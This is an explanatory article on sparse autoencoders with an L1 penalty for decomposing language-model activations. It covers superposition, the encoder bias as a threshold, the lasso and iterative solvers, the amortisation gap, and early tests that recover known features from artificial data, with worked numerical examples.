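# Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty: how the objective, the encoder bias and the norm constraint decompose language model activations

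## Features, dictionaries and the parts of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a list of numbers that the language model computed while processing text and produces an approximate copy by adding together a few directions from a much longer learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, which the raw numbers mostly do not. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed within weeks of each other that the method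 worked on small language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer carries a vector for each token from its first layer to its last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) pass each token's vector through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.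 The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation vector, x, is the list of n numbers at one such place for one token. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They took the neurons' values, so n was 512. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, where n was 512 and 1,024 respectively.

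The features a sparse autoencoder can find depend on where in the model the activations are taken from. The residual stream holds whatever has accumulated up to that layer, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, while the output of an MLP or attention layer holds only what that layer contributed. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

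### Neurons, features and superposition

Much early interpretability research read activation vectors one entry at a time, treating each neuron as a unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, the idea that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. The approach works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single entries in the residual stream to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

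The alternative is to look for directions rather than entries. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent as a direction in activation space. In the classic example, from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Only this sum has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words and still be represented as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of "feature" but does not fully commit to any of them, and the term remains somewhat loose.

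A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more than n features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, two given features are rarely active together, and the interference may be an acceptable tradeoff for storing more features.

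The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, each represented by an arrow of length 1 at 120° to the other two. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, measuring the activation vector along each arrow gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, so all three values are recovered correctly from two dimensions. If two features are active with equal strength, the result for each is half its true strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

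Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, in which two on-off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each is on with probability p, independently of the other. A decoder with a ReLU fails only when the features collide, meaning both are on, and it explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That share is 67% when p is 1/4 and 99% when p is 1/100. The best purely linear decoder explains 50% however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on both sparsity and a nonlinearity to remove the interference.

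Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real models.

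Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they look. Two features at right angles do not overlap, but both will show up in every neuron if their directions are at 45° to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. However, the case for sparse autoencoders does not depend entirely on the superposition hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition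 would be useful even if part of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

### The decomposition problem

Suppose the picture is roughly right. The task is then to write each activation vector as

x ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where b_d is a fixed offset, the dᵢ are directions shared by all inputs, and the amounts fᵢ are zero or positive, with nearly all of them zero on any one token. Nobody knows the directions in advance, and nobody knows the amounts. All that researchers have is a very large pile of activation vectors. The set of directions is the dictionary, and it is overcomplete when it has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions (m > n). Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions for their 512 neurons and concentrated on one of 4,096.

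Overcompleteness makes the problem ambiguous. In the triangle, the amounts (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) produce the same point, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. Infinitely many combinations produce each activation vector, and sparsity singles one out. Even with a known dictionary, finding the sparsest combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Good approximate methods exist for sparse dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues tried several before choosing the cruder autoencoder. They chose it partly for scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to extract features.

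### One pass through the autoencoder

The autoencoder has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder subtracts the pre-bias b_d from the input activation, which centres the data, and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_e, which has one row for each of the m hidden units. It then adds the encoder bias b_e, one number per unit, and applies the ReLU. The resulting values f₁ to f_m are the latents. A negative entry in b_e works as a threshold, since the unit's matrix product has to exceed the absolute value of that entry before the latent becomes non-zero.

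The second step is the decoder, whose matrix W_d is the dictionary, with the directions dᵢ as its columns. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent, sums the results and adds b_d back to produce the reconstruction x̂. Each column has length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the latents just by lengthening the columns.

Papers often call the latents "features" as well. It is better to keep the two terms separate, because we need evidence to tell whether a given latent matches anything the language model represents.

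The triangle is an example with n = 2 and m = 3. The columns are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). To keep the arithmetic short, the rows of W_e are the same three vectors, although Bricken and colleagues learned W_e as a separate matrix. The decoder bias b_d is (1, 1), every entry of b_e is −0.2, and λ, the weight on the penalty in the loss, is 0.4. The first input contains two units of d₂, and the second contains two units of d₁ and one of d₂.

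| Quantity | One feature active | Two features active |
|---|---|---|
| True amounts | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| x | (0, 2.73) | (2.5, 1.87) |
| x − b_d | (−1, 1.73) | (1.5, 0.87) |
| W_e(x − b_d) | (−1, 2, −1) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) |
| After adding b_e | (−1.2, 1.8, −1.2) | (1.3, −0.2, −1.7) |
| Latents f | (0, 1.8, 0) | (1.3, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (0.1, 2.56) | (2.3, 1) |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.79 |
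| λ × sum of latents | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Loss | 0.76 | 1.31 |

On the first input, the autoencoder finds the right direction but gets the amount slightly wrong. On the second, interference from d₁ exactly cancels the signal from d₂, so the second latent stays at zero. The true amounts (2, 1, 0) would rebuild x perfectly with a loss of 1.20, but the encoder, which is one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, does not produce them with these weights. Real dictionaries have hundreds of dimensions in which to keep directions apart, so interference this severe should be less common, but the encoder is still a fast approximation to a harder search for the best amounts.

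### The loss and the measures of success

Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d to lower the average, over all the activation vectors, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term of the objective is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values, which is the same as λ times their sum because the ReLU rules out negative latents. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. They use the L1 penalty instead because it pushes weak latents all the way to zero.

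Reducing the reconstruction error can increase the L1 penalty. In the first column of the table, raising the active latent from 1.8 to 2 would make the reconstruction perfect but increase the loss from 0.76 to 0.80.

The L1 coefficient λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and its value is hard to interpret without knowing the paper's conventions. Bricken and colleagues report λ = 0.004 for their largest dictionary, but their code averages the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector instead of summing it. Their value is equivalent to a λ of about 2 in the formula above. Templeton and colleagues used 5 after rescaling the activations to a standard size, and they warn that this value only makes sense with that rescaling.

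Three measures recur in the experiments. Mean squared error is the average of the first term over many inputs, sometimes also divided by n. Some papers convert it to the share of variance explained. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token. The three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with an L0 below 300, which in the largest means that fewer than one latent in 100,000 was non-zero on a typical token.

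Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model needs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it by way of the model's own prediction loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. One runs the model intact, then with x̂ in place of x, then with zeros in place of x, and computes

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − intact loss) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

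If the three losses were 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0, the score would be 90%. A perfect copy scores 100% and a copy that is always zero scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. They acknowledge that these figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Deleting a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal tests, they reached similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

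None of these measures refers to meaning, and no term in the loss rewards a latent for matching a concept. The method is unsupervised, so it needs activation vectors but no labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, gives an extreme case. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation vector, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, but the dictionary would be a lookup table that explained nothing. Researchers cannot check the latents against a language model's true features, because those are unknown, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) finds that several common substitute tests are noisy or misleading.

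Sparse autoencoders are trained only on activation vectors, not on how a direction affects the language model's output, so that effect is an independent check on what a latent represents. If a latent fires on Arabic text, and turning it up also makes the model produce Arabic, the change in output is new evidence that the latent represents Arabic. Bricken and colleagues switched off the latent they had labelled "Arabic script" and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

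## 1996–2015: why an L1 penalty gives zeros and what the encoder bias does

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder comes from research on vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular position, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a search for sparse descriptions of images would produce the same patterns. They cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes and treated each patch as a weighted sum of 192 patterns. They learned the patterns by minimising the squared error of the sum plus a penalty that was higher when the activity was spread over many weights than when it was concentrated in a few. Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented edges, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The algorithm also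 recovered the known components of artificial images, even when those components overlapped.

This method, sparse coding, alternates between searching for the best weights for each image with the current patterns and adjusting the patterns slightly to lower the average cost. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the L1 penalty |x|, and got similar results with each. Their main figures use log(1 + x²). Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covers the case that matters most for language models, where there are more patterns than dimensions. Because the patterns overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones that a given image needs, and the weights are no longer a purely linear function of the image.

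### The lasso

With an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, the search for the best code is

minimise ‖x − W_d f‖² + λ‖f‖₁ over f

where x is already centred, so that b_d drops out. Statisticians call this problem the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), after a 1996 paper by Robert Tibshirani. It has the same loss as a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that the lasso is free to choose any f for each x, while an autoencoder has to produce f with its encoder.

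The lasso also has a statistical interpretation, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give in *Representation Learning*. If the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve and the amounts in f follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, then the lasso solution is the most probable code for x. They caution that other statistical interpretations fit the same formula. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) point out in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers who study language models usually choose the level of sparsity to balance interpretability against reconstruction. These researchers do not estimate λ from a known distribution of features.

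Penalising the number of non-zero entries in f would be more direct, but there are too many combinations to check. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten directions from a dictionary of 4,096. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, suggest that exact answers are practical only with fewer than about 30 candidates. Penalising the squares of the entries would be easy to compute, but it does not give zeros.

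A dictionary with a single direction d, of length 1, is enough to show the difference. Let x = a·d, with a positive. A latent with value f rebuilds x as f·d, so the squared error is (a − f)² and the loss is

(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0.

The slope of this loss is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when f = a − λ/2. If a is λ/2 or less, the slope is already zero or positive at f = 0. Any increase in f would then raise the loss, so the best value is 0. The full answer is

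f = a − λ/2 if a > λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise.

This rule is called soft thresholding. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) uses the same scaling and also has a threshold of λ/2. Papers that multiply the squared error by ½, as Mairal and colleagues do, get a threshold of λ.

With a squared penalty, the loss is (a − f)² + λf² and the best value of f is a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. The slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as f does, so removing the last small amount barely reduces the penalty. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ as f approaches zero. With a fixed penalty of λ for any non-zero latent, the best value of f is a if a² is greater than λ and zero otherwise. The table compares the three penalties at λ = 0.4.

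| True amount a | Penalty on the count | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 7.14 |

Only a penalty on the count of nonzero amounts gives exact zeros and leaves the surviving amounts correct. The L1 penalty shrinks every surviving amount by λ/2, a defect that researchers later tried to repair. But the lasso is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Daubechies and colleagues consider penalties on |f|ᵖ for p between 1 and 2. Lowering p increases the penalty on amounts below 1 and reduces it on amounts above 1, which favours sparse codes. They stop at p = 1 because the problem is no longer convex for smaller p.

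### The encoder bias as a threshold

A one-pass encoder can compute the lasso solution for one direction exactly. If the encoder's row is d and its bias is −λ/2, the product of the row with x is a, and the latent is ReLU(a − λ/2), which equals the lasso solution for every a. No other encoder has a lower loss on any of these inputs, so training by gradient descent favors this bias without anyone setting it by hand. The biases in the triangle example followed this rule, so a feature of strength 2 produced a latent of 1.8.

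The encoder remains exact for an orthonormal dictionary, whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If aᵢ is the product of dᵢ with x, then

‖x − W_d f‖² = (a₁ − f₁)² + … + (a_m − f_m)² + constant

where the constant is the squared length of whatever part of x lies outside the reach of the dictionary. No term involves two latents at once. The lasso therefore splits into m separate one-direction problems, and an encoder with W_e equal to the transpose of W_d and −λ/2 in every entry of b_e solves all of them.

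### The encoder bias as a filter for interference

An overcomplete dictionary cannot be orthonormal, and when its directions overlap, the encoder bias also has to offset the overlap. Suppose two directions, d₁ and d₂, have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 between them, and the input is exactly d₁. If the encoder's rows are the same as the dictionary's columns, the first latent is 1 before the bias is added and the second is 0.6, although the second feature is absent. A bias of −0.6 brings the second latent to zero. The first latent needs the same bias to be zero when the input is d₂, and this reduces its value from 1 to 0.4 when the input is d₁.

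With λ = 0.4, the possible codes for this input compare as follows.

| Code for the input d₁ | Latents | Squared error | λ × sum of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with biases of −0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Encoder with biases of −0.6 | (0.4, 0) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Lasso solution | (0.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The stronger bias gives a lower loss here than −λ/2 does, even though it makes the reconstruction much worse. Neither setting matches the lasso.

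A bias is also fixed, while interference grows with the strength of the feature that causes it. If the input is 2d₁, the second latent is 1.2 before the bias, and a bias of −0.6 still leaves 0.6. If the input is 0.5d₁, the same bias sets the first latent to zero and the autoencoder misses the feature. A learned bias is therefore a compromise across all the strengths and combinations in the training data. Encoder rows that differ from the dictionary columns, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, can reduce the interference, but they cannot remove it for every input when there are more latents than dimensions.

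### Iterative solvers

The lasso gets (0.8, 0) in this example because the value of one latent affects the value of another. Once d₁ is in the reconstruction, very little of x is left for d₂ to account for. This effect is called explaining away, and Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a burglar alarm. The alarm suggests a burglary, but a radio report of a small earthquake accounts for the alarm, and a burglary becomes unlikely again. A one-pass encoder computes each latent without using the values of the others. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) gives the example of two edge filters at nearly the same angle, where an edge that matches one filter activates both.

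The standard remedy is to compute the code in repeated steps. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which Daubechies and colleagues proved to converge, starts from f = 0. For latents that cannot be negative, it repeats

f ← ReLU(f + (1/L)W_dᵀ(x − W_d f) − λ/(2L))

where L is a constant at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of W_dᵀW_d. Each step measures how much of the unexplained part of x lies along each direction, adds a fraction of that to the latents, subtracts a threshold and applies the ReLU. Since f starts at zero, the first step is just ReLU((1/L)W_dᵀx − λ/(2L)). This is one pass through a sparse autoencoder's encoder, with the same negative bias for every latent. All the correction for overlap happens in the later steps.

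In the two-direction example with L = 2, the first three steps give (0.40, 0.20), (0.54, 0.18) and (0.62, 0.13). The second latent reaches zero at the seventh step, and the first keeps rising towards 0.8.

Gregor and LeCun wanted to compute codes fast enough for real-time image recognition. They kept the form of ISTA but fixed the number of steps, and trained the matrices and thresholds to predict the optimal code. They called this learned ISTA, or LISTA. On 10 × 10 image patches with a dictionary of 400 directions, they measured the squared error between the predicted and optimal codes. A trained one-pass encoder had an error of 4.82, LISTA with one extra step had 2.45, and LISTA with seven had 1.62. FISTA, a faster but untrained variant of ISTA, had an error of 22 after one step and needed 35 steps to match LISTA with one extra step.

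By these figures, the one-pass encoder did fairly well. It was about twice as far from the optimal code as LISTA with one step, but training had brought it much closer than an untrained step. The approximation made even less difference to classification. In a test on handwritten digits, with a learned solver of a related design, a classifier misread 1.66% of digits when it used one-pass codes and 1.33% when it used exact ones, which took about 37 times as long to compute. Gregor and LeCun also tried learning the shape of the encoder's nonlinearity, and the result was very similar to soft thresholding, with slightly rounded corners.

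Chaudhry and colleagues consider LISTA impractical at the scale of large language models. For m latents, the matrix that lets them inhibit one another has m² entries. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents, so this matrix would have about 17 billion entries, compared with 67 million in the encoder matrix.

### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference means learning one function that produces codes for all inputs, instead of solving a new problem for each. The amortisation gap is how much worse the resulting codes are than the best codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector. In the triangle example with two active features, the encoder's loss was 1.31.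 The lasso solution is (1.6, 0.6, 0), with a loss of 1.04, so the gap is 0.27.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder cannot avoid such a gap, even where recovery is possible in principle. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, n measurements are enough to identify K active features out of m if n is larger than roughly K log(m/K). For ten active features out of 4,096, that expression is about 60, far below the 512 dimensions that Bricken and colleagues had. However, this estimate leaves out a constant factor and assumes that small groups of directions are close to orthogonal.

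Linear algebra is enough to prove that an encoder without biases cannot recover every code with one or two active features if the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more features (m) than the input vector has entries (n). Suppose that the encoder could. When feature i is active alone at strength 1, latent i must have a pre-ReLU value of 1, and every other latent must have a value of zero or less. These values are linear in the input, so when features i and j are both active at strength 1, each latent's value is the sum of its values for the two features alone. Latent i must still have a value of 1, so feature j must contribute exactly zero to it. The same is true of every pair, so the pre-ReLU values for the m single features form an identity matrix, which has rank m. But each value is a linear function of a vector with n entries, so the rank can be at most n, which contradicts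 m > n. O'Neill and colleagues say that the result also extends to encoders with biases.

The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible sparse code, so it does not show how large the gap is on typical data. Earlier theorems showed that a ReLU encoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary can identify the active features with high probability when the codes are random. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are consistent with the theorem because they allow the encoder to fail on some codes.

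They also measured the gap on artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true codes, meaning the amount of each feature present, and the recovered ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, did better still. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. An encoder's errors can therefore affect the dictionary as well as the codes, because training adjusts the dictionary to suit the codes that the encoder produces. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the encoders trained directly on the true codes,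 the extra layer helped slightly more than in the small test. Sparse coding's lead shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language.

The results on a real language model are less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems with 16,896 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The standard autoencoder had a normalised squared error of 0.061 with an L0 of about 36. The encoder with a hidden layer reduced the error by about a tenth, to 0.055, and the L0 to about 31. An iterative solver reached an L0 of about 19 after they discarded tiny values, but its error was higher, at 0.070, and they say they had not optimised it for this scale.

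The same experiment is relevant to Bricken and colleagues' concern that a stronger encoder might extract features that the language model itself cannot use. A second language model wrote an explanation of each of 500 latents per system, and another copy used the explanations to predict where the latents would fire. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that simple encoders are not necessary for interpretability. They add that a transformer builds its activations through many layers, so limiting the encoder to one seems too restrictive. But a latent can be easy to explain even if the model doesn't use it, so the scores don't show whether the stronger encoder's features are ones the model can use.

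Overlap between directions also makes the lasso solution harder for the encoder to approximate. Chaudhry and colleagues show that the solution becomes more sensitive to small changes in x as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between active columns approaches zero. For two directions with cosine c, that eigenvalue is 1 − c, so when they are nearly parallel the encoder has to learn a function that changes very abruptly. The lasso can also select the wrong features. Its classical guarantee of finding the right ones requires that the inactive directions not correlate too strongly with the active ones, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily break this condition.

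### Biases in early autoencoder research

The L1 penalty was not the usual way to make autoencoders sparse before 2016. Bengio and colleagues found it in few papers, though they thought its role in sparse coding would make it seem the most natural choice. Some researchers penalised log(1 + f²) instead, and others pushed each unit's average activity towards a small target such as 0.05. Bengio and colleagues knew of no clear comparison between these options.

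Another approach was to penalise the biases directly, pushing them more negative so that units would fire less often. Bengio and colleagues warned that the weights could compensate. If a unit's bias falls, training can enlarge its encoder weights until it fires as often as before, and the larger weights make optimisation harder. A penalty on the latents discourages this because larger encoder weights produce larger latents, which increase the penalty. Fixing the length of the dictionary's columns prevents the decoder weights from growing to compensate for smaller latents.

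Arpit, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (2016, first posted in 2015) that sparse firing requires an encoder bias. They assumed centred data and encoder weights of limited length. Without a bias, a unit's average reading is then zero, whatever its weights. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the unit fires on half of all inputs, and a bias of −2 reduces that to about 2%. A unit without a bias can be sparse only if a few inputs give it very large readings and the rest give slightly negative ones, and the limit on the weights restricts how large those readings can be.

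This argument is weaker for rare features. After centring, a feature that is absent from 99% of inputs gives slightly negative readings on those inputs and large positive ones on the rest. If no other features interfered, its latent would be zero whenever the feature was absent, even without a bias. In an overcomplete dictionary, other features do interfere, and their interference can easily exceed that small negative margin.

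Arpit and colleagues also analysed how a penalty changes the bias during training. For ReLU latents, the slope of the average L1 penalty with respect to a latent's bias is λ times the fraction of inputs on which the latent fires. The penalty therefore pushes the bias down, most strongly for the latents that fire most often, while the reconstruction error can push it up. They prove that each training step lowers a latent's average reading if the penalty's slope exceeds a bound set by the size of the reconstruction error.

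Arpit and colleagues tested this with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits and small colour images, keeping every weight vector at length 1. Two of their penalties have no slope with respect to a ReLU unit's bias, and strengthening these did not change the fraction of active units. The same penalties do have a slope when the ReLU is replaced with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and strengthening them then produced sparser firing. This is good evidence that the penalties worked mainly through the biases rather than the directions of the weights. When the lengths of the weights could vary, the pattern became unpredictable.

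However, O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with and without biases on artificial data and found that the biases made no statistically significant difference to reconstruction, sparsity or the recovery of the true features. Their data had three of 16 features active at once, or about 19%. Latents in language model autoencoders fire far more rarely, so a firing threshold probably matters more there.

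## December 2022: recovering known features from artificial data

A sparse autoencoder might reach an equally low loss with directions other than the ones that produced the data. With a language model, nobody can check whether it has found the right ones. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, therefore tested the method on artificial data built from directions they chose. They thought it plausible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the data well but miss these directions, and were slightly surprised when it found nearly all of them.

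### The data and the autoencoder

The true features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of about five of these directions, each multiplied by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

They chose the active features in several steps so that some would be more common than others and some would be more likely to occur together. They drew one number per feature from a correlated normal distribution and converted each number to its percentile, giving a probability between 0 and 1. They made these probabilities decay exponentially from the first feature to the last, then rescaled them so that five features would be active on average. Finally, they switched each feature on or off at random according to its probability. The features are correlated only through their probabilities, so once those are fixed, each feature is switched on or off independently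 of the others.

The autoencoder was the one described earlier, but without the pre-bias b_d. In the basic experiment it had 512 latents, one for each true feature. The loss divided the squared error by the number of dimensions n and the L1 term by the number of latents m:

loss = (1/n)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/m)‖f‖₁

Multiplying this by n gives the usual form of the loss, with λ = αn/m. For 256 dimensions and 512 latents, λ is half of α.

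### Mean max cosine similarity

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge compared the learned dictionary with the true one using mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, they found the learned column with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these maxima over all the true features. Comparing the dictionaries column by column would not work, because even a perfect autoencoder would learn the features in an arbitrary order.

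Suppose that three true features point at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, and the learned columns point at 10°, 120° and 180°. The best match for the first feature is the column at 10°, with a cosine of 0.98. The second feature has an exact match, with a cosine of 1. The closest column to the third is 60° away, with a cosine of 0.5. The MMCS is the average of these three cosines, or 0.83.

A mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. A random dictionary scores above 0 because some column will align slightly with each feature by chance. With 512 random columns in 256 dimensions, the MMCS is about 0.2. In similar experiments with 256 and 512 features in 128 dimensions, Pierre Peigné's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023) reports scores below 0.3 before training and 0.99 after it.

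MMCS also does not penalise duplicate columns or columns that match nothing, because extra columns never lower it. A single column halfway between two features at right angles counts as a 0.71 match for both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use two stricter scores in *SynthSAEBench*. One pairs columns with features one to one, so that no column can count twice, and the other counts how many different features the columns match. Both use only the dictionary, so neither shows whether the encoder computes the right amount of each feature.

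### Results on the artificial data

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained many autoencoders with different values of α and found that they recovered the features well when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many latents were active at lower values, and too few at higher ones. In the notation used here, this range is a λ of about 0.015 to 0.15. By the soft-thresholding rule, a latent with no interference would then lose λ/2, or at most 0.075, from an average strength of 0.5.

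Dictionaries recovered almost all of the true features when they had one to eight times as many columns as there were features, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging for work on language models, where the number of features is unknown and researchers would have to guess high.

Dividing the L1 term by m also made larger dictionaries seem to need a larger L1 coefficient, which would have meant searching over dictionary size and coefficient together. If m doubles and α stays the same, λ halves, so to hold λ at 0.1 in 256 dimensions, α has to be 0.2 with 512 latents and 1.6 with 4,096. *(Replication) Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) removed the division, which Sharkey later called a silly choice, and found that one coefficient worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes.

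Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also recovered the features with an alternative to the L1 penalty, denoising autoencoders, which have to reconstruct clean data from noisy inputs. They trained these on a simpler dataset in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated. The MMCS was usually very slightly lower than with the L1 penalty. The range of workable noise levels was also narrower than the range of workable L1 coefficients, so the noise level would have been another sensitive setting to tune.

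### Why reconstruction error does not reveal success

An autoencoder with 512 latents can reconstruct any 256-dimensional vector perfectly without recovering any of the known features. This happens, for example, when its decoder columns and encoder rows are the 256 coordinate axes and their negatives, and all its biases are zero. Each positive entry of x passes through the latent for its axis and each negative entry through the latent for the negated axis, so the error is zero. The MMCS of this dictionary is about 0.2, the same as for random columns.

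On the artificial data, the latents of this autoencoder would add up to about 16 on a typical input, while the true strengths add up to 2.5. The L1 penalty therefore favours the true features by a wide margin, but it has little influence on training if λ is very small. This fits Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's observation that autoencoders with too low an L1 coefficient had low reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly.

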